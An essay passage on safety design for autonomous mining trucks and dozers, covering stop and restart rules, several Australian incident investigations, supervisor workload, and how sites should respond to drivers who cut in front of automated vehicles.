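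| Halted state | An all-stop, a remote stop or a fault that needs an operator's attention | An operator acts, possibly from a distant control room | Nobody on foot until the truck is in approach mode |
| Approach mode | Somebody selects it so that people can reach the truck | Somebody on board acts | Trained staff on foot |

The last column is an inference from the definitions, and each mine sets its own rules. The entry for the halted state is strict, even though the truck is waiting for a human decision, because the operator who makes that decision may be hundreds of kilometres away and unable to see the ladder. According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, the 2015 Western Australian code lists remote restarts from an inappropriate location as an example of a risk.

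A machine is in a "safe state" if the risk assessment puts the risk of a hazardous event at an acceptable level, whether the machine is running or shut down. A truck driving along an empty road can therefore be in a safe state, while a stationary truck in exception mode with somebody on its ladder is not. In its 2015 code, the Department of Mines and Petroleum, Western Australia, recommends systems that "fail to the safe state", which a designer can't achieve just by making the truck stop.

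### Who has to act before a machine restarts

ISO 17757 requires any site with a remote supervisor system to give the supervisor an all-stop, which halts every machine under their control. It requires a remote stop only where the site's risk assessment shows a need. A remote stop works from a portable device and halts either the machines within a set range of the device or every machine in the zone. After either kind of stop, an operator must intervene before a machine moves again.

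The current edition is slightly stricter than the first. ISO (2019) requires a means of putting every machine into a halted state from a safe distance, whereas the 2017 edition required only a means of stopping it. The 2017 definition of an all-stop covered every machine in the autonomous operating zone, but the current one covers every machine that the operator supervises. If two controllers each supervise 25 trucks in the same pit, one controller's all-stop could leave the other 25 trucks moving and still meet the definition.

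How quickly a stop takes effect also depends on the network. For autonomous machines, ISO measures braking performance from the moment the braking subsystem receives its command on board. The measured distance leaves out how far the truck travels while a supervisor's stop message is on its way, which is 11 metres for each second at 40 km/h. The supplier's figures for the delay between pressing the button and braking are useful because they include this time.

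The restart rule is in the clauses on all-stop and remote stop, so it covers stops that a person triggers. According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, the standard requires the machine to maintain a safe state or safe operation when positioning, perception or communications fail. That seems to leave designers free to let the machine restart by itself when the problem clears.

There is a good reason to let trucks restart automatically. If each of a controller's 25 trucks stopped briefly once an hour, say for a grader near its lane, and every restart needed human approval, the controller would get a request every 2.4 minutes on average. Controllers who approve dozens of harmless restarts in a shift will probably start to approve them without looking. At Jimblebar, people had already cleared trucks to drive past obstacles that turned out to be real. Automatic restarts avoid this problem, but they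 are dangerous if somebody has walked up to the truck while it was stopped.

### The trucks that had not lost communication

On 29 December 2019, a trailer that provided wireless coverage at a Western Australian mine failed, and two autonomous trucks stopped. The site sent two operators to recover them manually. According to WorkSafe WA's report 286, staff believed that the autonomous trucks in the area could not start driving again on their own.

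In fact, both trucks were still connected. They were in exception mode because of the avoidance boundaries around nearby vehicles that had lost communication. A vehicle that has never broadcast its position has no boundary, but this system evidently kept the boundary around a vehicle after losing communication with it. That is sensible, because the system can no longer detect whether the vehicle has moved.

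Someone then gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area. As the two operators moved to board the trucks, staff deactivated the last vehicle that had lost communication, and its boundary disappeared. The trucks resumed their last command, sounded two horn blasts and drove forward. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

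Haight and Burgess-Limerick conclude that all the systems functioned as designed. The trailer is an obvious exception, but their conclusion holds for everything that happened after it failed:

- The trucks stopped when the positions of nearby vehicles became uncertain.
- The boundaries around the silent vehicles stayed in place and held the trucks.
- Deactivating a vehicle removed its boundary. This is normally useful, since a pickup that is out of service shouldn't block a haul road indefinitely.
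- With no boundary in their way, the trucks resumed their work.
- Before moving, they sounded their horns.

Each of these system behaviors is reasonable, but together they meant that staff released the trucks by shutting down the vehicles around them. The control system accounted for the vehicles it had data on, but it had no data on the two people beside the trucks. They had no avoidance boundary, and the trucks' sensors had not detected them. Haight and Burgess-Limerick argue from this case that mines also need hazard analysis methods that don't start from a failed part.

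The operators broke a rule by not checking that the trucks were suspended, the site's term for a state that is safe to approach. But whoever gave the instruction to deactivate the vehicles shared their mistaken belief about the trucks, so the people in charge of the recovery were unlikely to catch the error. WorkSafe WA says that earlier communication problems may also have desensitised the operators. If trucks that stopped in previous outages usually had to wait for a driver, it would be natural to assume that these would too.

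WorkSafe WA required, among other actions, better training and a risk assessment wherever staff may override safety controls. It also suggested considering whether to move stranded trucks by remote control or have them follow another vehicle. This seems more promising, because nobody would then have to board a truck whose state is in doubt.

The control software could also put a truck into a halted state as soon as the site sends a recovery crew to it. Manual reset is a similar safeguard in general machine safety. A forum post, *5.2.2 Manual reset function*, reproduces a clause that appears to come from ISO 13849, one of the standards that ISO 17757 cites for safety-related control systems. Under this clause, a stop triggered by a safeguard lasts until conditions are safe for restarting. If the risk assessment shows a need, a person must then confirm the restart by a separate, deliberate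 action. That action alone must not set the machine moving.

With such a reset, the two trucks would have stayed put when the last boundary disappeared. Anyone who thought the trucks were stranded would have had no reason to press it.

### The restart at Christmas Creek

Ten months earlier, on 11 February 2019, an autonomous truck had reversed into a parked one at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine. In *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident*, Burton (2019) reports the company's account that the truck was moving slowly and nobody was hurt or at risk of injury. Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said the collision "was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system".

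The newspaper The West Australian, quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, reported that the truck stopped when it lost its connection. When Wi-Fi coverage returned, the truck's lidar detected the parked truck behind it, and the truck stayed where it was, but then it reversed into the parked truck. According to AMSJ's *Autonomous truck incident FMG*, which relays the same newspaper's reporting, the rear corner of the moving truck hit the other truck's cab.

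Haight and Burgess-Limerick think there was clearly some kind of error involving the Wi-Fi link between the truck and the control room. They add that the consequences could have been quite different if an occupied light vehicle had been behind the truck. It is also worrying that the impact was to the cab, where somebody recovering or calibrating the parked truck would have been sitting.

The company and its critics may mean different things by "system". *Not so autonomous*, a news report on the collision, reports both the chief executive's denial and the suspected Wi-Fi dropout. The two are compatible if "system" means only the truck and its driving software. But ISO's definition also covers the supporting infrastructure, and its first example is a communications network. By that definition, a dropout that helped cause the collision would be a failure within the system.

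Even the narrower meaning doesn't explain why a truck would detect an obstacle and then reverse into it. The detection may have lapsed, since these trucks detect objects poorly in reverse, or somebody in the control room may have cleared the obstacle, as happened at Jimblebar. The regulator's single-sentence public summary doesn't establish the reason. Fortescue promised a full investigation, and the regulator planned to review its findings.

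The collision with an excavator at Goonyella in August 2023 also seems to have happened as a connection returned. Fail-safe design usually focuses on what a machine does when it loses something it needs, such as a signal or power. These cases suggest that designers should give as much attention to what it does when the signal or power returns, because people may have moved close to the machine by then.

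### Fourteen seconds at Wilpinjong

By contrast, the dozer that hit an excavator at the Wilpinjong coal mine in May 2019 didn't stop when it needed to. The best account is the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019), the result of a joint investigation with the mine's owner, Peabody Energy, and worker representatives.

The dozers worked in a zone about 300 metres long and 135 metres wide, divided into 30 slots and surrounded by two electronic boundaries. The outer boundary set off an alarm if a vehicle with the right equipment crossed it, and the inner one stopped any dozer that began to cross it. Neither could help with an excavator that was already inside the zone and had work to do there.

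Neither the dozers' control system nor the person supervising them could track the excavator's position. The excavator had never had the dozers' positioning system, and a damaged sensor on the boom had disabled its other tracking system. Its driver had to rely on the radio and on looking around, but the excavated dirt blocked the view of the dozer in slot 16.

At the start of the shift on 27 May, the driver saw a windrow between the high rock face and slot 16, as the site procedure required. At about 10.30, a supervisor inspected the area and sent the excavator to build a bank along the top of the face. After a meal break, the driver discussed the rest of the shift with the trainee who was supervising the dozers and with the trainee's instructor. Nobody mentioned where each dozer was working, and the driver believed they had all moved to the southern end.

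The driver went back to work at 1.30 pm and moved south. About ten minutes later, the excavator entered slot 16, facing away from the dozer reversing towards it. The dozer was travelling at about 7 km/h, according to the NSW Resources Regulator's preliminary account, *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and manned excavator* (2019).

The dozer pushed the 120-tonne excavator about 1.5 metres sideways into the base of the face. It kept reversing towards its programmed position and hit the excavator several more times. The driver called for help on the radio, but other people were talking on the channel. By the time the driver had switched channels and reached the trainee, the dozer had stopped. The contact lasted about 14 seconds, and the driver had no way to stop the dozer other than the radio.

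A fault check on the dozer's own movement ended the contact. Its tracks had been slipping for five seconds, which the control system treated as a failure to move as expected. This check depends on the obstacle being heavy. A pickup would have resisted much less, and the dozer might have pushed it against the rock without its tracks ever slipping. Even the excavator driver was lucky, because the excavator's cab was about as high as the heavy ripper box on the back of the dozer.

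The driver broke the rule against working in an active slot, but did so under a mistaken belief, which several people could have corrected. The NSW Resources Regulator lists the missing windrow, inspections that did not notice the gap, inconsistent training and the incomplete discussion after the meal break. The mine's risk assessment had considered collision avoidance equipment for manned machines, but managers decided it was not reasonably practicable.

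### What Peabody changed

That equipment was in use about four months later, when the investigators published their findings. The excavator now shares its position with the dozers. If a dozer comes within 25 metres of the excavator's centre, an alert sounds, and at 20 metres the dozer stops automatically. The system also stops a dozer if the excavator enters the dozer's slot.

At 7 km/h, a dozer covers the five metres between the two boundaries in about two and a half seconds. A supervisor who is busy with another machine can't do much in that time, so the protection comes almost entirely from the automatic stop.

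According to Mining Monthly, Peabody now lets drivers of manned excavators stop all the semi-autonomous dozers from their cabs, and requires everyone who enters the area on foot to carry a device that stops every dozer within 400 metres. The zone measured about 330 metres from corner to corner on the day of the collision, so a person with the device could have stopped every dozer from anywhere in it.

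The stop control and the automatic stop protect against different mistakes. The excavator driver was facing away and didn't know the dozer was coming, so the stop control alone would probably not have prevented the first impact, though it could have cut the 14 seconds to perhaps two or three. The automatic stop would have worked even if the driver noticed nothing, as long as both machines were sending their positions.

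That condition is the weak point of the new arrangement. With the electronic systems in place, the mine no longer needs windrows inside the zone, according to the NSW Resources Regulator. On the day of the collision, a single damaged sensor had disabled the excavator's tracking system. The supervisor's pre-start checklist now covers the new systems. This check should catch a fault that exists when the shift begins, but somebody still has to notice one that develops later. Manned machines must also stay at least two slots away from an active slot, which is about 20 metres if the slots were of equal width. This rule still protects people when the electronics fail, but only if the driver knows which slots are active, and the excavator driver didn't.

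The system also has a 30-second override that lets the supervisor recover a dozer that has stopped at a boundary. At 7 km/h, a dozer can travel 58 metres in that time. Without an override, nobody could move the dozer away from the excavator by remote control. But as in the recovery at the Western Australian mine, the override suspends the protection when people may be nearby.

### One person, several machines

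At the time of the collision, the trainee was dealing with another dozer, which had stopped and needed attention. The main screen showed four camera views from the selected dozer, and a small side panel showed two from each of the others. The dozer in slot 16 was visible there, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick find it understandable that the trainee didn't predict the collision. The mine also had cameras overlooking the whole area, but nobody had reset them, and their picture shared a screen with another system.

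As a check on the supervisor, the software stopped a dozer after 12 passes without any intervention and kept it stopped until the supervisor reconnected to it. This guards against the supervisor forgetting a dozer altogether, but not against a vehicle entering the dozer's path on the fourth pass.

A machine with a fault attracts attention because it needs help, so supervisors will tend to look away from the machines that are working normally and still moving. The NSW Resources Regulator also found that staff had moved dozers by remote control unusually often that day, at least five times by 1.30 pm. The mine had gone from one semi-autonomous dozer in 2015 to four in 2018, but its risk assessment had not considered whether more dozers and more frequent movements required additional controls.

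Crews at the NorthParkes mine tested how many underground loaders one person could supervise. Supervising four was possible but too tiring, so they settled on three. The operators have to fill each bucket by remote control, so the number doesn't apply directly to haul trucks, which need less help per trip.

Twenty-five trucks are too many for one controller to watch. If a controller looked at each truck for five seconds in turn, a truck travelling at 40 km/h would cover nearly 1.4 kilometres between looks. The controller also has to build roads and answer the radio. An all-stop in the control room can work well when somebody reports a danger, but a site can't realistically count on the controller to notice a pickup in front of a truck.

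Tiredness makes this worse. A study by Chirgwin, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote, describes controllers who went up to six hours, and sometimes a whole shift, without a break. Often there was nobody to replace them. A colleague who steps in takes on the extra work, so one controller could briefly be running two fleets of 25 trucks.

Western Australia's 2015 code offers little help with this because it does not apply to remote operations centres, where mine operators increasingly put their controllers. Its recommendations on training and supervision could still be useful there, but following them would be voluntary.

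### Who should hold a stop control

A person near the machine usually has the best chance of noticing danger in time, but at many sites that person has to call the controller, who has to hear the call, identify the machine and stop it. This worked when a slow drill rig crossed a line of cones in May 2018, but at Wilpinjong the radio call took longer than the collision.

Everyone who works close to autonomous machines, on foot or in a vehicle, should therefore have a stop control. Under ISO 17757, whether a site needs a remote stop depends on its risk assessment, and Wilpinjong shows how that assessment can go wrong. Assessors who have never seen a certain kind of collision may assume that the existing controls are good enough. The NSW Resources Regulator says the question about an additional control should be "why not?"

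The main argument against giving everyone a stop control is that people will use it unnecessarily. If an all-stop halts 25 trucks and the controller needs one minute to check and restart each in turn, the mine loses about five and a half truck-hours of production. Staff who have caused such a delay for nothing may later hesitate when the danger is real.

An advantage of remote stops is that a shorter range limits the disruption from a mistaken stop. The 400-metre range at Wilpinjong covers a whole dozer zone, but on a haul road it could also stop trucks on another ramp that pose no threat to anyone. A truck at 40 km/h takes 36 seconds to cover 400 metres, so a shorter range might be enough there. The range has to allow for network delay and the longest stopping distance on a wet downhill slope.

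Some emergencies justify stopping everything. In January 2018, lightning struck an autonomous truck on a ramp in a Western Australian pit and made a tyre explode. A worker saw it, somebody made an emergency call, and the site stopped all its autonomous trucks and evacuated an area at least 400 metres across. Nobody could have kept the usual boundaries up to date while people were leaving in a hurry and vehicles were turning up in unexpected places.

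Who can undo the stop also matters. ISO 17757 requires an operator to act before the machine restarts, but its definition of an operator isn't limited to the person who pressed the button. A mechanic could halt a truck and start to inspect a wheel, and a controller who thinks the problem is over could then restart the truck. A sensible rule would let only the person who stopped the machine release it, or require the controller to speak to that person first. Approach mode gives better protection, because the truck then stays stopped whatever the controller does.

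### When stopping is dangerous

A stop control is useful only if stopping makes people safer, and sometimes it doesn't. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. ISO 17757 requires autonomous machines to be able to brake while maintaining safe operation, including in adverse conditions.

The lane breaches at Jimblebar after network dropouts suggest that an immediate stop is a poor response to a lost connection when nothing is in the truck's way. A truck sliding out of its lane could hit a vehicle that would otherwise have been safe. An all-stop creates the same risk on a larger scale because it also brakes trucks far from the danger, some of them perhaps on steep or slippery roads.

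Somebody may also have to recover a truck that has stopped. Whenever a machine can't restart by itself, a person has to go into an area that automation was supposed to keep people out of. The October 2018 collision on a ramp and the 2019 near miss both happened during recoveries.

Letting a truck keep driving after it loses its connection is risky. Haight and Burgess-Limerick note that a communications failure can make a remote stop unavailable and prevent the truck from receiving accurate positions. At 40 km/h, the truck would travel 111 metres in ten seconds, and nobody might be able to stop it remotely in that time.

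A reasonable compromise is to brake according to the reason for the stop. With a person or vehicle ahead, the truck should brake as hard as the road allows. If it has only lost its connection and its sensors detect nothing ahead, it could slow gently and stay in its lane. At 1 m/s², it would stop from 40 km/h on level ground in about 11 seconds and 62 metres. The gentler stop is defensible only if people rarely turn up in those 62 metres without a working transmitter, so it is harder to justify at a site that lets visitors drive in behind an escort than at one with a well-guarded gate.

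## How a machine should treat people who break the rules

In January 2018, a light-vehicle driver failed to give way and passed less than ten metres from an autonomous truck that had braked to a stop. The site found out only from the truck's replays. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think this was probably over-trust, though they allow that it may have been an extreme case of not noticing.

Drivers sometimes fail to see haul trucks. NSW Resources investigated a collision between a light vehicle and a haul truck at the Ravensworth mine, and thought the light vehicle's driver might have recognised the intersection but been unable to detect the truck. High windrows may have hidden it, and background lighting could have confused drivers. The investigators also considered that the driver might have seen the truck but misread the road. The summary of the 2018 case doesn't mention windrows or lighting,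 so it doesn't rule out a similar problem.

The driver may have been acting from habit, an explanation the reviewers don't discuss. The mine's give-way rule was the reverse of the one on Australian public roads, so a driver following habit would have expected the truck to wait and would have seen nothing to report afterwards. SafetyLine's *Reportable incidents* describes a near miss that looked just as reckless. A dump truck driver passed within five metres of a parked light vehicle, in clear view, without calling anyone. The root cause was poor training, including what a colleague had told the driver about stationary vehicles.

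Over-trust and habit both fit the 2018 summary well. An interview might have settled which explanation was right, or replays from other days showing whether the same driver usually gave way.

### Better brakes can invite more crossings

If a machine always yields, people can learn to take advantage of it. In the extreme case, people push in front so often that the robot hardly moves, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, trace this problem to software that stops the robot whenever an obstacle is in the way.

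Mine staff can learn to expect autonomous trucks to stop for them without testing one. A Rio Tinto spokeswoman told Australia's Mining Monthly that the company's autonomous trucks "will stop automatically if they detect a passenger vehicle approaching". A driver could easily take that as a guarantee, since it doesn't mention that a truck may not stop in time on a wet road or at a short distance. Hiring may add to the problem. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe a Chilean mine that interviewed more than 200 employees for jobs in its autonomous system and assessed, among other things, how much they trusted such systems. This probably screens out people who would resist the technology, but the most trusting candidates may rely on it too much.

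A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a driver can save time worth B by crossing in front of a truck. If q is the chance that the truck fails to stop and H is the harm if it does, the driver crosses when

B > qH

With N crossings, the total expected harm is NqH. Suppose drivers cross 100 times a year and the truck fails to stop once in 1,000 crossings. That gives 0.1 collisions a year. Better equipment then cuts q to one in 10,000, but more people now think crossing is worthwhile, and crossings rise to 500 a year. That gives 0.05 collisions a year, so expected harm only halves even though the truck is ten times less likely to fail to stop.

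The example is pessimistic because it assumes every crossing is deliberate. A driver who has forgotten the rule or misread the screen isn't considering q, so better brakes protect that driver without encouraging more crossings. If 80 of the original 100 crossings were accidental and only the 20 deliberate ones rose fivefold, there would be 180 crossings and 0.018 collisions a year, a fall of 82%. The encroachment records contain too little information about drivers' intentions to determine which mix is realistic.

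Drivers also act on what they believe q to be, and experience can mislead them. Suppose that 95 of 100 crossings happen on dry roads, where the truck fails to stop once in 10,000 times, and five on wet roads, where it fails once in 100. The five wet crossings account for 84% of the expected harm. A driver with years of dry crossings may judge the risk fairly accurately on a dry day but underestimate it by a factor of 100 after rain.

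### What pedestrians do around driverless cars

No mine seems to have published how often people cut in front of autonomous trucks per encounter, or whether they do it more as they get used to the trucks. At Jimblebar, recorded incidents with light vehicles per hour driven fell. This is weak evidence against a surge in crossings, because staff may not have recorded a crossing if the truck stopped comfortably. The best evidence on how familiarity changes people's behavior therefore comes from road research.

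Soni and Fox had 27 people each make 20 crossings in front of a real self-driving vehicle with a safety operator on board. The vehicle moved at 0.2 metres a second, so participants had to take small steps to match its speed. When the two were on course to meet, the software chose between full and half speed at random, using probabilities from a game-theory model called Sequential Chicken, so the vehicle didn't always yield. The pedestrian went first in 57% of these situations.

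The operator made three emergency stops. The people involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have behaved less aggressively without this protection. They took a risk because they knew they were protected, and the reviewers suspect the driver in 2018 did the same. Still, three stops in 540 very slow crossings are little help in estimating how often a pickup driver would take such a risk.

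The researchers also estimated how much participants wanted to avoid a "crash", which in their model includes a near miss. In the best fit, participants treated a crash as only as bad as losing three seconds. Someone who felt that way would cross to save one second unless the chance of a crash was above one in three. People surely value their lives more than that, and Soni and Fox point to the vehicle's low speed and the operator's presence as likely reasons for the result. They also didn't test a vehicle that always yields, so we can't tell from the experiment how much bolder people would become in front of one.

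People's behaviour changes more clearly when they know what a vehicle will do. *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (2023) describes a virtual-reality study in which a yellow signal meant that a car had detected the pedestrian and would stop if they stepped out. People responded by stepping out immediately. When some groups of cars showed a blue signal, meaning they would not stop, people waited longer at the kerb and in the middle of the road.

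Most people check what a vehicle is doing. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), participants waited for the approaching vehicle to pass in 92% of cases when it didn't yield, and over 90% crossed in front of it when it did, usually once it had stopped or nearly stopped. But a flashing sign that identified a non-yielding vehicle as automated slightly increased the share who crossed in front of it, perhaps because they expected an automated vehicle to give way.

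These studies suggest that some mine staff will probably take advantage of trucks that reliably stop, but they don't show how many. Mine staff see the same trucks every day, so they have far longer than people in an experiment to learn how the trucks behave. But their site training and the risk of losing their jobs may discourage them from taking advantage.

### Braking for someone who is in the wrong

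The truck was right to brake in January 2018, whatever the driver was thinking. Two experienced researchers with a written summary could only say what the driver's motive probably was, and a truck has a second or two and no information about motives. Braking for someone who is taking advantage of the truck loses the mine a little time, but failing to brake could kill someone who made an honest mistake. Running someone over would be unjustified even if they were proven to have broken the rules deliberately.

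Driverless vehicles on public roads already work this way. Aurora's *Anticipating and avoiding a collision with a red light runner* describes a driverless truck that waited after its light turned green because a pickup was approaching too fast to stop. The pickup ran the red light four seconds after the truck's light changed. Waymo, the robotaxi company, reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and attributes the reduction largely to how its cars respond to vehicles running red lights. Both the figure and the explanation come from Waymo, but it makes sense that a car avoids many crashes by yielding to these vehicles even when its own light is green.

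The usual objection to stopping is lost production. A truck that brakes from 40 km/h, waits ten seconds and then accelerates at 0.3 m/s² loses about half a minute. A fleet of 50 trucks works 600 truck-hours in a 12-hour shift, so losing 1% of that time would take 720 such stops, or more than 14 per truck. Queues behind the stopped truck would add to the loss, as would any stop that a controller has to clear. Even so, conditions in a mine are far from those that cause the freezing robot problem, because few people are on the roads and the mine's operators can find out who they are.

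How a truck yields also matters. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle--Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) notes that a vehicle that slows early and gently may be able to speed up again without stopping completely, and that people perceived late, abrupt braking as aggressive.

### The case for holding the right of way

Waymo found that yielding too readily caused problems. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), the company set out to make its cars "confidently assertive". A senior product manager said that overly passive cars become disruptive, and that Waymo needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco.

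Sequential Chicken gives this a theoretical basis. As a pedestrian and a vehicle approach each other, each becomes more likely to yield, but there is always a small chance that neither will. That risk gives the pedestrian a reason to let the vehicle go first sometimes. Soni and Fox suggest that the threat needn't be a collision, because people also dislike a vehicle coming too close.

Assertive cars have drawn complaints. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, reports that the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars that didn't stop for him at a marked crosswalk. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* describes one video in which he took one step off the kerb and stopped to see what the cars would do. Waymo said that its cars look for signs that a person intends to cross, such as forward motion.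 Fowler replied that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk.

This dispute is mostly about people who are waiting. A haul truck can reasonably drive past a pickup that has stopped at an intersection, and probably should, because if it stopped for every waiting pickup, drivers would learn that they can ignore the give-way rule. The truck still has to be able to stop if the pickup pulls out.

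Refusing to brake for somebody who is already in the way is much harder to defend. A threat can only influence people who are making a choice. The water-cart driver who misread the map in June 2019 wasn't testing whether the truck would stop, and a truck that held its course would have hit the cart. It might be tolerable for a small delivery robot to come uncomfortably close to people, but a 290-tonne truck on gravel cannot do so safely.

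The threat is also unnecessary, because haul trucks already fail to stop frequently enough to deter a well-informed driver. Soni and Fox suggest that people would value avoiding a real collision at millions of seconds. If H is five million seconds, or about two months, crossing to save ten seconds is worthwhile only if the truck fails to stop less than once in 500,000 times. Probably no haul truck is that reliable on a wet road. Showing drivers replays of trucks sliding would correct their estimate of q without making any truck more dangerous.

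### Recording what happened

A mine can discourage deliberate crossings through what happens to the driver afterwards. If p is the chance that somebody follows up a crossing and D is what this costs the driver, the driver crosses only when

B > qH + pD

Suppose D is the loss of one 12-hour shift, or 43,200 seconds. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing it is an expected loss of 43 seconds, more than the ten seconds saved. Drivers don't do this calculation, and a short conversation after every crossing would probably work better than a rare suspension. Talking to drivers afterward is also safer than having the machine hold its right of way, which could cause a collision with a driver who made an honest mistake.

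Recording violations also shows where the site is at fault. If five drivers fail to give way at the same intersection in a month, the intersection is probably confusing, and managers would take longer to discover this if they disciplined each driver separately.

The objection is that the site awareness system allows surveillance, because a manager could in principle use it to examine a driver's whole shift. An executive quoted by NRSPP, an Australian road safety partnership, says that vehicle tracking isn't about being a "big brother" but about peace of mind, and that it helps managers respond when something goes wrong. That is a manager's view, and drivers may feel differently if a colleague has lost a job because of the same data.

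The mine should take their objections seriously for safety reasons too, because a driver who resents the tracking might switch off the transmitter. Haight and Burgess-Limerick list deliberate circumvention among the human problems that automation brings. The mine should treat a silent transmitter as a reason to stop nearby trucks. It could also make drivers less tempted to switch transmitters off by keeping data only from the minute or so around each braking event, and by letting the driver see the replay and explain it before a manager draws conclusions.

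### Warnings, slower trucks and wider boundaries

A warning is easy to give and helps most when a driver hasn't noticed the truck. It does little for someone who has seen the truck and expects it to stop. Warnings also lose their effect when repeated. At NorthParkes, an operator who was used to constant fault messages missed a critical one. If a horn sounds every time a truck passes within 50 metres, people will soon stop looking up. The truck should therefore warn only vehicles that are on course to enter its path.

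The content of a machine's signals matters too. In the virtual-reality study, people treated the yellow signal as an invitation. A light on a haul truck that meant "detected, will stop" could have the same effect on a pickup driver in a hurry. A signal that the truck is about to turn gives the driver useful information without implying that the truck will yield.

After an encroachment, the control system could slow every truck in the area. This would protect people regardless of who was at fault, and would be sensible if a driver seemed lost or unwell. As a routine response, it would be unfair to everyone else and might encourage more encroachments. A truck at half speed takes twice as long to pass, so a waiting driver would save more time by cutting in.

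It may be better to enlarge the avoidance boundary around only the vehicle whose driver broke the rules, for the rest of the shift. Trucks would brake earlier and more gently near it, and nobody would first have to decide whether the driver was careless, confused or defiant. But a careless driver would get even more priority, so a supervisor should also speak to the driver soon.

People could also misuse boundaries. A dozer driver who wants trucks to wait could park so that the boundary covers their lane. There is no published case of this, but Pascoe and colleagues (2023), in *From truck driver to systems engineer*, interviewed 25 employees at a Western Australian mine and found that they relied on local adaptations in situations the system's design hadn't covered. If dozer drivers started parking this way, the mine should ask why they had no proper means of holding the trucks.

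### Taking away someone's access

Withdrawing access protects everyone on site from a person who keeps taking risks, even when nothing else has changed their behaviour. *Paul Conicella v MSS Strategic Medical and Rescue Pty Ltd T/A MSS* (2025), a ruling by Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, shows that losing access can also end a career.

In April 2024, an emergency response supervisor at the Saraji coal mine drove to a fire at 113 km/h on a haul road with a limit of 60. The supervisor was steering with one hand and holding a radio in the other while a colleague got dressed in the passenger seat. After hearing that the fire was out and nobody was in danger, the supervisor slowed only to 90, citing the chance that it would reignite. The mine's operator, BMA, withdrew the supervisor's site access. The supervisor's employer, a contractor, unsuccessfully asked BMA to reconsider,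 then offered the supervisor a job as a security guard elsewhere. When the supervisor declined, the contractor dismissed them, and the Commission upheld the dismissal.

The supervisor had a good motive, at least at first, but a truck or a pedestrian on that road would have faced the same danger whatever the motive. The Commission accepted evidence that speed limits applied even in emergencies and found the conduct serious enough on its own to justify dismissal. The case also shows how much power the mine's operator has, because a contractor's employee who loses access to one site can lose the job even if the employer objects.

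An electronic gate could automatically suspend a driver's access after a serious encroachment, and a short suspension while somebody reviews the replay seems reasonable. A person should decide on any longer exclusion, after hearing from the driver. The driver may still be inside the zone when the suspension begins. In the near miss of December 2019, trucks began to move because staff had deactivated the vehicles around them, so a suspension must leave the boundary around the driver's vehicle in place until the vehicle has left the zone.

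### What the site should punish

Australian decisions allow mines a wide range of penalties. *Full Bench confirms breach of critical safety procedure justified dismissal* (Tehan and Permezel, 2020) reports an appeal ruling that breaking a critical safety procedure can justify dismissal even if it put nobody at risk. That supports acting on a crossing like the one in January 2018, when the truck stopped in time and nobody was hurt. But the ruling applies only in certain circumstances, and mines also use milder penalties. The journalist Karma Barndon reports that BHP gave a worker a formal warning for driving a light vehicle into an active mining area before all the machines there had shut down.

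Failing to report an incident doesn't always justify dismissal either. The mining company South32 dismissed an underground coal miner for driving too fast through a zone shared with pedestrians, losing control of the vehicle, not reporting the incident and not properly answering questions about it. The miner won an unfair dismissal claim, according to My Business' *Mine worker failed to report incident, but dismissal was unfair*. South32 appealed and lost. HR Daily's *Worker's reinstatement "in no way" undermines safety obligations* quotes the appeal bench's view that taking the miner back would not stop the company from meeting its safety duties.

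These rulings are about employment law, and a penalty can be lawful without making anyone safer. For safety, the most useful question is whether a penalty would have changed what the driver did. It might well deter somebody who crosses in front of trucks to save time, but it can't deter a driver who never noticed the truck. Punishing that driver may also do harm, because other drivers will learn to keep quiet about their mistakes. A mine that wants to hear about near misses should treat a driver who reports one much more leniently than a driver it catches through a replay.

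Breaking a rule repeatedly suggests deliberate disregard for it, but doesn't prove it. HRD's *Multiple safety violations lead to dismissal despite unblemished history* describes a technician at the Bengalla coal mine who entered the footprint of a haul truck four times in about two hours without first locking it out, in breach of the mine's "Golden Rule 1". The technician was on their first shift back after an injury and had expected to do training instead of hands-on maintenance. A manager would need to know these circumstances as well as the violations before deciding what to do.

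### Rules that many people break

When many people break the same rule, the rule or the workplace may need to change. In a Fair Work Commission case about waste trucks, a driver admitted to driving from the pickup side of the cab, against a clear and well-understood safety rule. The driver said this was often safer, quicker and easier, and at least some colleagues did the same. They may have been wrong about the safety, but retraining people who already understand a rule is unlikely to change much. The employer would do better to find out why the rule is inconvenient.

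Right-of-way rules are a particularly doubtful safeguard. After a fatal collision between a haul truck and a light vehicle at a multi-lane intersection with few signs, British Columbia's chief inspector of mines issued a hazard alert. According to the BC Mines Investigation Unit's (2024) summary, the inspector questioned how well such rules alone can protect people, and recommended engineered controls and changes to road design. Burgess-Limerick and Haight, in *Lessons for the safe implementation of automation in mining*, likewise want designers to remove as much of the risk as possible before managers try to control the rest.

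Some rules, such as speed limits, are necessary even when people ignore them. A mine should relax a rule only if the risk assessment supports it. Otherwise it can keep the rule's aim and make compliance easier, for example by moving a road so that drivers no longer have to cross in front of the trucks.

The mine from January 2018 could have used its replays to count how many other light vehicles failed to give way to trucks turning at that intersection. If there were no others, a supervisor needed to talk to one driver. Dozens of cases would have meant that the mine's give-way rule contradicted the one its staff followed on public roads, and a stop sign would probably have helped more than a warning letter.

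## Construction sites, where people and machines mix

A mine tracks many of the vehicles its people drive, so it can count how often they break a rule, and a supervisor can usually find the rule-breakers the next day. A construction contractor has much less control. Several subcontractors may share the site, some of their workers stay for only a few days, and much of the work is on foot. The machines are smaller and often have different owners, so there may be no shared network to show where everyone is. Members of the public may also be just outside the fence.

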